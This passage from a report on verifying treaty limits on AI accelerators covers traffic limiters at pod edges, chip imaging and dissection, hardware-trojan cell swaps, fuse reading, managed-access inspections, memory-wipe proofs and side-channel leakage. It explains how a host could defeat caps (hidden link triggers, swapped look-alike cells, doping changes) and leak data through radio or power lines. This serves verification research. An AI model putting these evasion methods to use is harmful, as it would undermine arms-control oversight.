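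Counting data is much easier than recording what it contains. *Network Traffic Hashing* describes Amodo Design's attempts to calculate a digest of every packet on a 400-gigabit link, so that inspectors could later check declared workloads. A data processing unit reached only about 162 gigabits per second with its built-in hardware. A 32-core server processor could keep up at realistic packet sizes, but Amodo Design doubted that a server for every link would be acceptable in an agreement covering more than 10,000 links. A limiter avoids most of this work because it doesn't process the contents, which should also make it easier for a host with classified workloads to accept.

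Lucid Computing would allow far more traffic than the other proposals. Its 1-gigabit cap, for a pod of 72 accelerators, is a thousand times as high as the one Scher and Thiergart proposed for 128. The company chose it because models that receive many images might take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second. It estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would still need at least 350 times as many accelerators, or take 350 times as long. Part of that increase comes from a router that sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard for one pod to pass results to a particular other pod.

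These figures are provisional because Lucid Computing produced them with an AI research tool and has not yet built or attacked the system. According to the brief, its guarantees are also weaker for models smaller than the current largest. The proposed cap is almost ten times Scher and Thiergart's reduced figure of 13.1 megabytes per second for training Llama 3.1.

### Which readings need physical protection

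Every reading that passes through the host's equipment needs some protection, but how much depends on what inspectors want to conclude from it. A fast link or an extra processing unit is evidence against the host even if the test ran on an unprotected server. Protection matters when inspectors want to use a good result as evidence of compliance.

| Reading | What needs protection | What could still defeat it |
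|---|---|---|
| Link speed on a joint test machine | The test machine, between visits as well as during them | A restored link that waits for a secret command |
| Latency map | The machine and driver that run the program | Firmware that hides restored units |
| Signed firmware measurement | The accelerator's package, plus the server's processor and memory if inspectors rely on their signature | A firmware flaw, or a maker that helps the host |
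| Traffic through a pod's limiter | The limiter, its log and every other route out of the pod | Training that fits within the limit or inside one pod |

The limiter is the best place to concentrate this protection, because each pod needs only one. Baker and colleagues note that operators can add devices outside the chips to existing accelerators, and that these devices can be designed mainly for security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also builds on methods that observe the network instead of relying on each chip. With the limiter protected, a host could alter an accelerator's internal links without gaining a fast route to other pods, as long as the pod's boundary stayed intact.

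To guard the boundary, Lucid Computing calls for cameras, server enclosures, random inspections and measures against wireless networking. It also wants inspectors to open the servers at least once to look for undeclared network parts. Each side may suspect the other of tampering with the limiter, so the company suggests installing two in series, one made by each side. Data would then pass no faster than the lower of the two limits. The host could encrypt everything before it reached the inspectors' device, which could then record only how much data passed and when.

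This arrangement works only for a cap at the edge of a pod. If the cap consists of fuses inside each accelerator, there is no single cable to guard, and a link that stays off until it receives a secret command could pass every test that involves running the hardware. Inspectors would have to examine the silicon to find it.

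## Imaging chips and taking them apart

A link that stays off during every test still needs circuits, and inspectors can look for them. Methods that leave an accelerator working show only its larger structures, and seeing its smallest circuits usually requires destroying it. The methods that show those circuits have missed small changes even on much simpler test chips. Nobody appears to have published a search for an altered cap on an accelerator, so the evidence comes from phone chips, microcontrollers and ordinary computer processors.

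### Boards and packages

Photographs should reveal most changes to a board's surface. X-rays can also show the copper tracks in its inner layers and the solder joints under the package, which makes them the natural way to check a cap that works by leaving links unwired.

Printed markings are no substitute for inspecting the chip itself. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes dissolving the casings of microSD cards that all carried the same brand and capacity, and finding that the chips inside varied widely.

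Commercial scanners that combine many X-rays into a three-dimensional image typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026). Tracks on a circuit board are usually tens of micrometres wide or more, so a scanner should show them easily. The finest wiring inside a package is about a micrometre across and would be harder to follow. A technician would probably have to remove the heat sink before scanning, but the accelerator should work afterwards.

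Ordinary X-rays reveal little about the die because silicon is nearly transparent to them. Huang notes that they can show a die's size and the position of the wires attached to it, but not much about its transistors. A host that replaced the die with another of the same size might pass this check.

### Infrared photographs through the back of the die

Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths above roughly 1,000 nanometres. Makers mount most high-performance chips face down, with the circuits towards the board and the blank back of the silicon towards the heat sink. An inspector can therefore shine infrared light into the back and photograph the reflection from the lowest metal layer.

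Huang imaged chips in infrared using two small infrared lamps and consumer cameras with their infrared-blocking filters removed. Each exposure takes several seconds, and the chip stays on its board unharmed. An earlier team had used a laser instrument that cost about a million dollars.

Huang's highest-resolution published image has one pixel for every 1.13 micrometres, close to the limit for this light. At that scale, a 24-megapixel camera would need about 30 photographs to cover an H100's 814-square-millimetre die. Inspectors could take them in minutes once they had reached the bare silicon, though some accelerators have a metal lid that a technician would have to remove first.

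Individual logic gates are too small to see. On a chip made with a 28-nanometre process, a typical gate is about 0.8 micrometres tall, and gates on current accelerators are much smaller. But Huang could identify and count larger blocks, including memories, data converters and the drivers that send signals off the chip. Even on processes below 10 nanometres, Huang expects to be able to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns.

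These photographs should be enough to check a cap made by leaving links out of the die. The transmitters and receivers for a fast link are typically hundreds of micrometres across, so a die with undeclared links should look different from one without them. The photographs would not show whether a fuse had disabled a link that was present.

Inspection might also reveal an edit to a chip's circuits. To reach the circuits of a chip mounted face down, a laboratory normally digs through the back of the silicon, leaving a hole much wider than the wire it wants to cut. A host could try to fill and polish the hole, but nobody appears to have tested how well that would work.

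Huang also proposes combining infrared images with a self-test built into the chip. A malicious chip could carry extra circuits that supply the right answers to the test. If the designer makes the test complicated enough, those circuits would need several square micrometres, and the images should show a change in the area. The designer has to plan for this before manufacture, so it would not help with accelerators already in service.

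### X-ray imaging in fine detail

A synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces extremely bright X-rays, can produce much finer X-ray images. In ptychography, researchers move the chip through the beam in small overlapping steps and record how it scatters the X-rays at each one. A computer then calculates which structure would have produced all the patterns. Because X-rays cannot pass through a chip edge-on, the researchers tilt and rotate it in the beam, a method called laminography.

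*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes imaging a chip made with a 16-nanometre process. An overview of a square 0.3 millimetres wide took 30 hours and resolved details of 500 nanometres. A closer view of an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours and resolved details of 19 nanometres. At those rates, the overview of an H100's die would take 31 years and the closer view about 4,400 years. The instrument can also only hold a sample of up to 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, which is too small for an H100.

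Levi and Aeppli expect brighter sources and better optics to increase the useful X-ray flux 10,000-fold. They project that surveying one square centimetre at 250 nanometres would then take less than 30 hours, which implies about ten days for an H100. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, project the same time for one square millimetre at 50 nanometres, which implies nearly three years for an H100. Both forecasts come from the method's developers. Three years after Levi and Aeppli's forecast, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, still considered high-resolution X-ray imaging too slow for large-scale chip inspection. Holler, Levi and Aeppli are among its co-authors.

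The sharpest images cover even less. In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged a chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, a record according to the institute's announcement, *New X-ray world record*. The sample, which they cut from the chip with an ion beam, was less than 5 micrometres across. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, though a brighter X-ray beam could in theory reduce this to one hour.

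Laminography's developers call it non-destructive because it doesn't require cutting a piece out of the chip. However, the chip must be polished down to a thickness of 20 micrometres, according to the technology news site HEXUS. An accelerator's die would have to be removed from its package before polishing, and it would be unlikely to work in a server again.

Huang also points out that anyone who handles a chip on the way to or from a synchrotron could tamper with it. Under a treaty, inspectors would worry that the host had swapped the chip before the scan, and the host could hardly return a chip to a classified machine after foreign inspectors had held it for several days.

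A laboratory instrument would make custody easier. Fonseca and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapted an electron microscope to produce X-rays and imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over ten hours. They reached a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres and estimated that two hours would have given images of similar quality. But the chip was made with 130-nanometre technology, which is more than 20 years old, and they had thinned it from both sides. Their instrument could image a few suspicious spots on a dissected accelerator but would be far too slow for a whole die.

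### Removing the layers

Laboratories most often image a chip's smallest structures by removing the material above them and using a scanning electron microscope. The microscope resolves details of a few nanometres but can only image a surface, so this process destroys the chip.

The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023). It used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations, with about 3.4 million cells in total. A cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as an inverter. A red team imitated tampering by creating ten differences between each chip and its design file, and a blue team had to find them. In some places the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in others it had a different working cell from the one in the file.

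The blue team ground and etched the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells. It photographed the whole area of interest, joined the photographs and aligned them with the design file. Software then searched for metal contacts where the file showed filler, and compared each working cell with another of the same declared type.

| Process generation | Area imaged (mm²) | Microscope time | Changes found | False alarms |
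|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

Altogether the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. An analyst could check a few hundred flagged cells by hand, so for chips of this size the false alarms are a nuisance but not a serious obstacle.

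An accelerator would be much harder to inspect this way. At the rates for the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take about three and a half years to image an H100's die, and the software would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Even this is optimistic, because the H100's circuits are several generations smaller and would need higher magnification.

Inspectors could save time by concentrating on the parts that matter for the cap. If the links, their fuses and the circuits between them covered 10 square millimetres, the same microscope could image them in about 16 days. The rest of the die might still contain another route for data to leave the chip, but infrared photographs could rule out anything as large as an additional fast link.

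The figures for a whole die in the next table assume that each method would work at the speed its developers achieved in tests.

| Method | Smallest detail | Time for a die of 814 mm² | Condition of the chip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial X-ray scanner | 300 nm to 1 µm | No published figure for an accelerator | Should still work |
| Infrared camera | About 1 µm | Minutes | Works, and stays on its board |
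| Synchrotron, overview | 500 nm | 31 years | Thinned, so probably unusable |
| Synchrotron, close view | 19 nm | 4,400 years | Thinned, so probably unusable |
| Laboratory X-ray microscope | 75 to 80 nm | Thousands of years | Thinned, so probably unusable |
| Layer removal and electron microscope | A few nm | 3.5 years, at the 28 nm rate | Destroyed |

### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope and better software might find the changes they had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of metal contacts in cells with the same width but different functions.

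Five pairs of cells still looked identical on the 28-nanometre chip, as did one pair each on the 90 and 40-nanometre chips. No pairs looked identical on the 65-nanometre chip, though some were very close. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. A sharper picture of the same layer would not distinguish two cells whose contacts are in the same places.

Their software found all 40 of the original changes. But the red team had chosen those changes at random, and an attacker who knew about the look-alike cells would choose its changes deliberately. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in the design of a small processor, which they did not manufacture. Exchanging two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor give every program full privileges. The original test is therefore a poor guide to how well inspectors would do against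 a state.

A factory might be able to defeat a cap by replacing a single logic cell. Suppose that one inverter sits between a fuse and the switch that turns on a link. If the factory replaced the inverter with a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged, a fuse set to disable the link would enable it instead. Electron microscope images might not reveal the replacement, but a simple link test would, because the link would start. To pass that test, the factory would have to add a hidden trigger. Dorschel and colleagues say that a trigger would require replacing many more cells, which would leave more changes to find in the microscope images.

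A designer can prevent the problem with little increase in chip area or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Barring such cells would be a sensible requirement for a future capped accelerator.

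No comparable detection test appears to exist for processes newer than 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as circuits shrink, though they had only one 28-nanometre cell library to work from.

Factories can also alter a transistor without changing its shape, by changing the doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. Huang says infrared imaging, X-ray ptychography and most electron microscopy would miss such changes. Specialised electron microscope techniques can show doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult across a whole die. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer alone cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Holler and colleagues suggest that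 X-ray fluorescence could detect the added elements, but report no test.

### Whether a laboratory can read a fuse

Some fuses are narrow strips of conductor that a strong current breaks or alters. A laboratory can often see the damage under an electron microscope after exposing the strip. Many newer chips use antifuses, which begin as insulators. Programming one forces a tiny conducting path through the insulation, and this path is much harder to see.

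Antifuses can be read, however. In January 2025 the security company IOActive reported extracting data from the antifuses of the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Its researchers opened the chip and scanned the memory with an ion beam, which makes connected metal and isolated metal differ in brightness. They could read the combined value of neighbouring pairs of bits, but not always each bit separately. No similar result for the link fuses of an AI accelerator appears to be public.

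Even if the laboratory read the fuse perfectly, it would still have to trace the path from the fuse to the link, because the host might have left the fuse alone and altered the circuit that reads it. The result would also apply only to that accelerator, since makers program fuses chip by chip after the silicon is finished.

Dissection would be more useful as a check on a cheaper method. If the maker's firmware can report the fuse settings in a signed statement, inspectors could collect statements from every accelerator and have a laboratory read the fuses of a few chosen at random. If the readings matched the statements, the other statements would be more credible, though a host could still have altered an individual chip to give a false report.

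### What to compare the images with

An image of a die is of little use unless inspectors can compare it with a design or a sample they trust. Puschner and colleagues had the design files because they took the role of a company checking chips that an outside factory had made from the company's design. They assumed that the design could be trusted and that any tampering had happened at the factory or in transport.

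A treaty inspector may not be able to trust the design file. If the designer is in the host's country, the file could contain a hidden way around the cap, and the chip would still match the file. Inspectors would have to understand how the circuits in the file enforce the cap before comparing the file with the silicon. For an accelerator with 80 billion transistors, that would be practical only if the cap were simple and its circuits were close together.

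Designers also have strong commercial reasons to keep these files secret. The imaging is sensitive too, because a laboratory that can confirm a circuit can also copy it. Levi and Aeppli promote their method partly as a way for companies to detect theft of their designs, and Holler and colleagues mention reverse engineering as a use.

Inspectors might not need the full design. Dorschel and colleagues used anonymised layout files, which identify the type and position of each cell, and learned what each type looked like from the images. A maker could supply similar files for the whole die and detailed drawings only for the circuits that enforce the cap. Holler and colleagues tried a similar comparison with X-ray images. They put a false piece of wiring into a design file and their software found the mismatch, although the test covered only a small part of one metal layer.

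The alternative is to compare chips with one another, which requires no design file. If the host edited a few accelerators after delivery, they should stand out against the unaltered ones. Comparison won't reveal a flaw that the factory built into every chip, because all the chips will match.

For an accelerator on general sale, the inspecting state could buy its own samples through dealers the host does not control, dissect them at leisure, and compare infrared photographs of them with photographs of the installed machines. This would reveal a special version that the maker had produced for the host, if the differences were large enough to photograph. It would not work for accelerators that the host's own industry made only for domestic use.

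### What one dissected chip implies about the rest

Factories print circuits on silicon by shining light through or off patterned masks. The H100's die nearly fills the largest area that current machines can print in one exposure, so each mask has room for only one copy of the pattern, and all the dies from one set of masks should have the same layout. If a laboratory finds an undeclared link on one die, inspectors can expect it on the others. With a smaller die, each mask usually holds several copies of the pattern, and a factory could alter just one copy.

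A clean result is less conclusive. A factory could make a secret batch with a second, altered set of masks. These would cost many millions of dollars for an advanced chip, but a state could afford them. If inspectors dissected five randomly chosen chips and found nothing, up to 45 per cent of the stock could still come from the altered masks, at 95 per cent confidence. Infrared photographs of all the accelerators would reduce this uncertainty by showing whether the undissected chips have the same large structures as the dissected ones.

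Inspectors would have to draw these chips at random from machines already installed. The host would have to accept the loss of each accelerator and be satisfied that no secrets remained in it.

Dissection remains a poor way to find changes that a host makes after delivery, since editing one accelerator does not affect the next.

### Can inspection make a foreign chip trustworthy?

Cankaya holds that processors made by another state should remain untrusted even after inspection, and imaging research gives good reasons for this. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against a factory that can alter a chip without restriction, and they studied only exchanged cells to keep the problem manageable. A state that controls a factory could also alter chips in other ways.

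But how much inspectors have to trust a chip depends on what they use it for. A processor that records traffic or signs statements for them must always behave correctly, and changing two cells might be enough to corrupt it. No existing method could rule out such a change on a modern die, so Cankaya's caution seems right for these devices.

A cap that works by leaving out links requires much less trust. Inspectors only need to know that the die has no fast way to send data out besides the slower links they have already capped. An altered transistor cannot do the job of a transmitter hundreds of micrometres across. Infrared photographs of every accelerator, with a few dissections to confirm what the visible blocks are, could provide strong evidence that the fast links are absent, even if the host's own factory made the chip.

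Chips capped by fuses are more like the processors that worry Cankaya. Their links are physically present, and the cap may depend on a few cells that a factory could alter in ways a laboratory would probably miss. An agreement that relied on fuses in foreign-made accelerators would therefore still need a separate limit at the edge of each pod.

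## Inspecting without exposing workloads or the site

Inspectors have to get close to an accelerator to photograph its die or test its links, but the host agreed to a capped accelerator so that nobody would see what it computes. Protecting these secrets is easier than protecting those of a nuclear warhead, where a close look could reveal the secret design, because most of an accelerator's secrets are data that the host can remove before inspectors arrive. A switched-off board with no data on it, inspected in a separate room, reveals very little. The surrounding building is harder to hide, and machines that keep running near the inspectors' equipment are the hardest to protect. Nobody appears to have rehearsed such an inspection at a data centre, so the procedure has to be adapted from chemical and nuclear inspections.

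### What an inspection could give away

A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough to hold all of Llama 3.1. Anyone who copied a running server's memory might get a complete model and the questions people were asking it. Other secrets are less obvious. The number of accelerators and the size of the power supply show how much computing the host can do, while changes in power use over a day may show whether it is training a model or running one. Cabling and layout show how the host has organised its network.

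The host must at least tell inspectors how many capped accelerators it has and where they are. States have accepted similar disclosures before. Baker notes that nearly all have declared their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But if a host declares a data centre as classified, the other side also learns which building to spy on.

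| Inspection step | What it could expose | How the host could limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the site | Location, number of accelerators, likely purpose | Hardly at all, because inspectors need the location and the count |
| Walking to a rack | Layout, cabling, cooling and power supply | Covers, a fixed route and escorts |
| Running a test program | Model weights and data left in memory | Clearing the memory and testing on a separate machine |
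| Measuring a pod's traffic | When the host is busy, and whether it is training or running models | Releasing only whether traffic exceeded the cap |
| Taking instruments near running machines | Radio, sound and electrical signals that carry data | Keeping inspectors' electronics away, and shielding |
| Recording fingerprints | A way to recognise the same chip elsewhere | Keeping the baselines on site |

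### Managed access

Under managed access, a host lets inspectors into a sensitive place on agreed terms and hides whatever is unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out such terms for challenge inspections, which one member state can request at a site in another. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products.

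The host may also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building. This would suit a data centre well, because inspectors would examine only a sample of the accelerators anyway. If the sample is 32 machines out of 10,000, they lose nothing by seeing only those 32, provided they can choose any 32.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. A host that refused to let inspectors into a server room would therefore have to offer an alternative, such as bringing the chosen boards out.

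No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a real confrontation. The rules have been used more at ordinary chemical plants, which are inspected routinely. Acts Online's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, a reprint of another part of the treaty, gives hosts the same right to manage access there.

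The convention's timetable would not suit accelerators because it would give the host time to restore a lot of hardware. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them in, which can total five days.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggested a related approach for military machines such as drones. Inspectors would examine only the "verification zones", such as the parts that fire a weapon, and leave the rest as "quarantine zones". They would assume a quarantine zone contained AI and check whether it could send commands to the weapon. For a capped pod, inspectors could assume the worst about everything inside and examine only the ways out. This would protect the workload completely, but it only suits a cap at the edge of the pod.

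### Covers over warheads

Missile inspectors have dealt with covered objects for decades. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* let them use agreed size criteria for containers, vehicles and covered objects to confirm the number of declared items and the absence of others. Size criteria work for missiles but would exclude almost nothing in a data centre.

New START also required inspectors to count warheads without seeing their design. Draft treaty text in *cable 09STATE95978*, an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, would have put them no more than five metres from the front of the missile, with a clear view of the covered re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere). The covers would have hidden each object's shape while still letting inspectors count the objects. The host would have had to prove any claim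 that an object was not a nuclear weapon, and could have chosen to do so with radiation detectors.

Covers at a data centre should follow the same principle. They could hide labels, screens and the internal arrangement of a pod, but would have to leave the outer cables visible, because inspectors are looking for extra cables.

### The British and Norwegian exercises

An information barrier goes further than a cover. It measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how the two countries built one and tested it in a mock inspection in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

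The barrier was a radiation detector and a simple electronic unit that compared the radiation from a sealed container with what the host had declared, showed a green or red light, and deleted the measurements. Inspectors used it four times and got a green light each time. The host controlled almost everything else. It took the inspectors' phones and watches, in theory made them change clothes, supplied their notepads, and read their notes on the way out. Its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

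Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles to their satisfaction. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some of them were able to take measurements unsupervised. The inspectors could not seal a covered tool that the host still needed, and the cover might also have hidden a container for stolen material. The host learned to consider requests together, because several harmless answers can together reveal a secret.

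Both teams nevertheless finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. This is only modest evidence that the method works, because nobody was assigned to cheat and the inspectors did not check the equipment the host supplied.

A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went worse. Its organisers told the host to put security first and respond to requests instead of offering help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's later report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the inspectors received no building plans, misunderstood what the building was for, and could not work out how material might leave it. The host would not discuss how its containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work. The two governments concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be worth much, and that the parties should agree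 on procedures and definitions well in advance.

The engineers went on to develop the barrier to check whether the ratio of two types of plutonium exceeded a threshold. They tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014. Norway and the United Kingdom still describe it as a research tool. Even a correct green light would not prove that the object was a warhead, a difficulty known as the initialisation problem.

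Accelerator inspectors are better off in this respect. They can examine a compliant accelerator in detail before the first visit, and if it is a commercial model, they can buy one. They may also need less of an information barrier, because a cleared board has few secrets left to protect.

### A sequence for one server

Combining these precedents with the tests available for accelerators gives a plausible procedure:

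1. The host stops all movement of hardware at the site, and the two sides draw the sample together.
2. Inspectors leave their phones, watches and other electronics in an office outside the secure area.
3. The host covers screens, labels and neighbouring racks, and leads the inspectors along an agreed route.
4. The two sides reveal the location of one chosen accelerator. From then on, inspectors keep its server in sight.
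5. The host stops the work on that server and cuts the power. A technician removes the disks and locks them in a box beside the rack.
6. After an agreed wait for the memory to empty, the technician takes out the chosen board and puts it in a container that both sides seal.
7. In a neutral room with no other computers running, inspectors compare the board with their photographs. The technician then connects it to a test machine that both sides have checked.
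8. The machine reports whether the fingerprint and firmware match the baseline and whether the links stay within the cap.
9. The technician returns the board to its slot, and inspectors seal the server.

If a test fails, a red light alone will not show why, so the parties should agree beforehand on what further measurements the machine may release.

Inspections appear to take up little computing time. If inspectors tested 32 randomly chosen accelerators a month in the hypothetical data centre, the accelerators would come from about 26 of the 78 pods. Even if each of those pods stopped completely for four hours, the host would lose about 0.2 per cent of the month's computing. Escorts, covers and delays to urgent work would probably bother the host more.

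### Clearing the memory, and proving it

The host needs to be sure that no secrets remain on the board, but it does not have to prove this to others. The memory of accelerators and ordinary processors loses its contents after the power goes off, usually within minutes. Disks keep their data, so the technician removes them. Small permanent memories on the board may also hold error records that hint at how heavily the accelerator has been used, so the parties would have to agree on which of these memories inspectors may read.

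However, the host must not wipe the firmware or any counter of firmware changes before the test, because that could destroy evidence of the host's own tampering.

Inspectors have a separate reason to want proof of erasure, because a hidden program left in memory could interfere with a test. Amodo Design has been developing such a proof for agreements under which inspectors check the workloads themselves. As samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes*, a post for the company, it works as follows:

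1. The inspectors' computer sends the server a random starting number.
2. The server uses it to calculate a very large set of further numbers, and fills its memory with them.
3. The inspectors' computer asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

Each number depends on others in the set, so a server that has kept hidden data in one of the chosen locations needs at least 65,536 steps to recalculate the number that should be there. The test server's processor could do only about 40,900 steps in a millisecond, so it would answer too late. If the host had kept 1 per cent of the memory for hidden data, 300 random requests would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

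The margin of 1.6 is rather small, since a host could hide a faster processor in the server. But samdorey considers a millisecond generous, so inspectors could probably shorten the deadline.

In the first experiments, Amodo Design erased more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, along with an attached disk. It then measured the calculation speed on a server with H200s and estimated that erasing a tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, excluding disks. A 1-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes to fill, so filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. The company corrected its original figures because they left out part of a security requirement.

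Even a successful wipe leaves some memory untouched, because the wiping program, the operating system and the drivers occupy it. Amodo Design aims to reduce this untouched memory to less than 1 gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte). That is too little for a large model but ample for a program that hides a restored link. It can therefore be proved that most of a server's memory has been cleared, but the proof would not rule out interference with a cap test. Moving the board to a joint test machine is simpler, since it leaves the host's disks, processor and operating system behind.

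### Instruments that both sides suspect

The inspectors could hide a recorder or transmitter in a test machine they supply, and the host could rig one it supplies to pass every board. Each side therefore has a reason to distrust the other's machine.

Under START, who supplied an instrument depended on its type. Inspectors used their own radiation detectors, but the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's implementing body, required them first to give the host one of nearly every item in the set to buy or examine. The host supplied the satellite receivers, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*.

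Examining one sample is not enough if the others might be different, but drawing samples at random makes cheating riskier. Suppose inspectors bring ten test machines that are meant to be identical, the two sides draw one at random to use, and the host takes the other nine apart. If the inspectors had put a transmitter in one machine, there would be only a one in ten chance that the draw picked it and left the host nothing to find. If they had put transmitters in two or more, at least one would be among the nine the host takes apart. When the host supplies the machines, the inspectors can take the spares apart in the same way.

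This works only if dismantling would reveal the trick. That's a good reason to build the test machine from old, simple chips, which a laboratory can examine far more thoroughly than an accelerator. The British and Norwegian barrier used modules made of standard commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module before use, then take the original away to check.

Inspectors could also measure each board twice, with a machine from each side, and investigate if the results differ. Cankaya proposes building monitoring devices from separate supply chains and comparing their outputs, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Inspectors could also test both machines on capped and uncapped boards in an order that the host does not know. This would immediately expose a machine that always showed green, but not one that waited for a secret signal before giving false results.

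The host will probably want to keep any machine that has touched its hardware. In the British and Norwegian design, inspectors could have every module back after use except the one that had processed the data, which is also the one a cheating host would be most likely to alter. With accelerators, the host could release more of the machine because the board was empty during the test. If the host won't release it, the parties could store the machine on site under both sides' seals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests setting monitoring electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles, so that later tampering would show.

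The parties also need to settle who may check what. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the two countries jointly negotiated the equipment. They still argued over it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The host wanted an equal part in checking the instruments, because a mistake could make it look like a violator. The inspectors had not expected to justify their decisions and found the requests controlling. When the inspectors refused, the host began to doubt their sincerity. A faulty instrument can harm an honest host as much as the inspectors, so the host should have a formal role in the checks.

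### Signals from running machines

Computers give off radio waves, sounds and electrical disturbances that can reveal what they are doing. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed that an antenna outside a building could pick up the image on a computer screen inside. In 2013 researchers showed how to steal encryption keys by listening to a processor. A switched-off board gives off no useful signals, but nearby boards may still be running and emitting them when inspectors collect it.

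The MIRI study surveys these side channels and ways to block them. It covers hosts that secretly send data past the inspectors' monitors, so its results only partly apply to inspectors who spy on the host. In one experiment it cites, software made a computer's memory chips transmit 300,000 bits per second by radio at close range, and 100,000 through 15 centimetres of concrete. In another, researchers sent 17 million bits per second through a steel block as ultrasound. These transmissions were deliberate, and an eavesdropper would usually get much less data from a machine that was not set up to send any.

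The study relies on a limit from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the highest possible data rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. To limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. A defender can do this by weakening the signal, adding noise, or both.

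The proposed design puts a metal enclosure around a group of eight racks, with bends in every opening for air, water and cables. Filters clean the power lines, jammers add radio noise, and the cooling water falls through air in a tank to interrupt sound travelling along the pipes. The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks.

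Nobody has built this design, which came out of three weeks of research. The cost of the power filters is especially uncertain. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but racks of accelerators need many more openings for air and cables. Commercial power filters also let low frequencies through. The study estimates that the 64 power cables of one group could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second, unless the defender also added noise to the cables.

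Two features of the design could expose the host's secrets to inspectors. First, the design allows leaks of a few thousand bits per second, on the grounds that copying a model with 70 billion weights at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak at that rate in a twentieth of a second. Second, the inspectors control the jammers, so they can subtract the noise from their own sensors' readings. A host worried about eavesdropping would need jammers whose noise the inspectors could not predict.

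For short visits, keeping the inspectors' electronics out of the server room is more reliable. Traffic limiters and sensors that stay there permanently are harder to handle. Cankaya would let both sides examine the sensors and would give the host a copy of everything a network monitor sends out. The host could also insist that inspectors come from varied backgrounds and watch one another, in case one of them works for an intelligence service.

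### Could the host swap the board?

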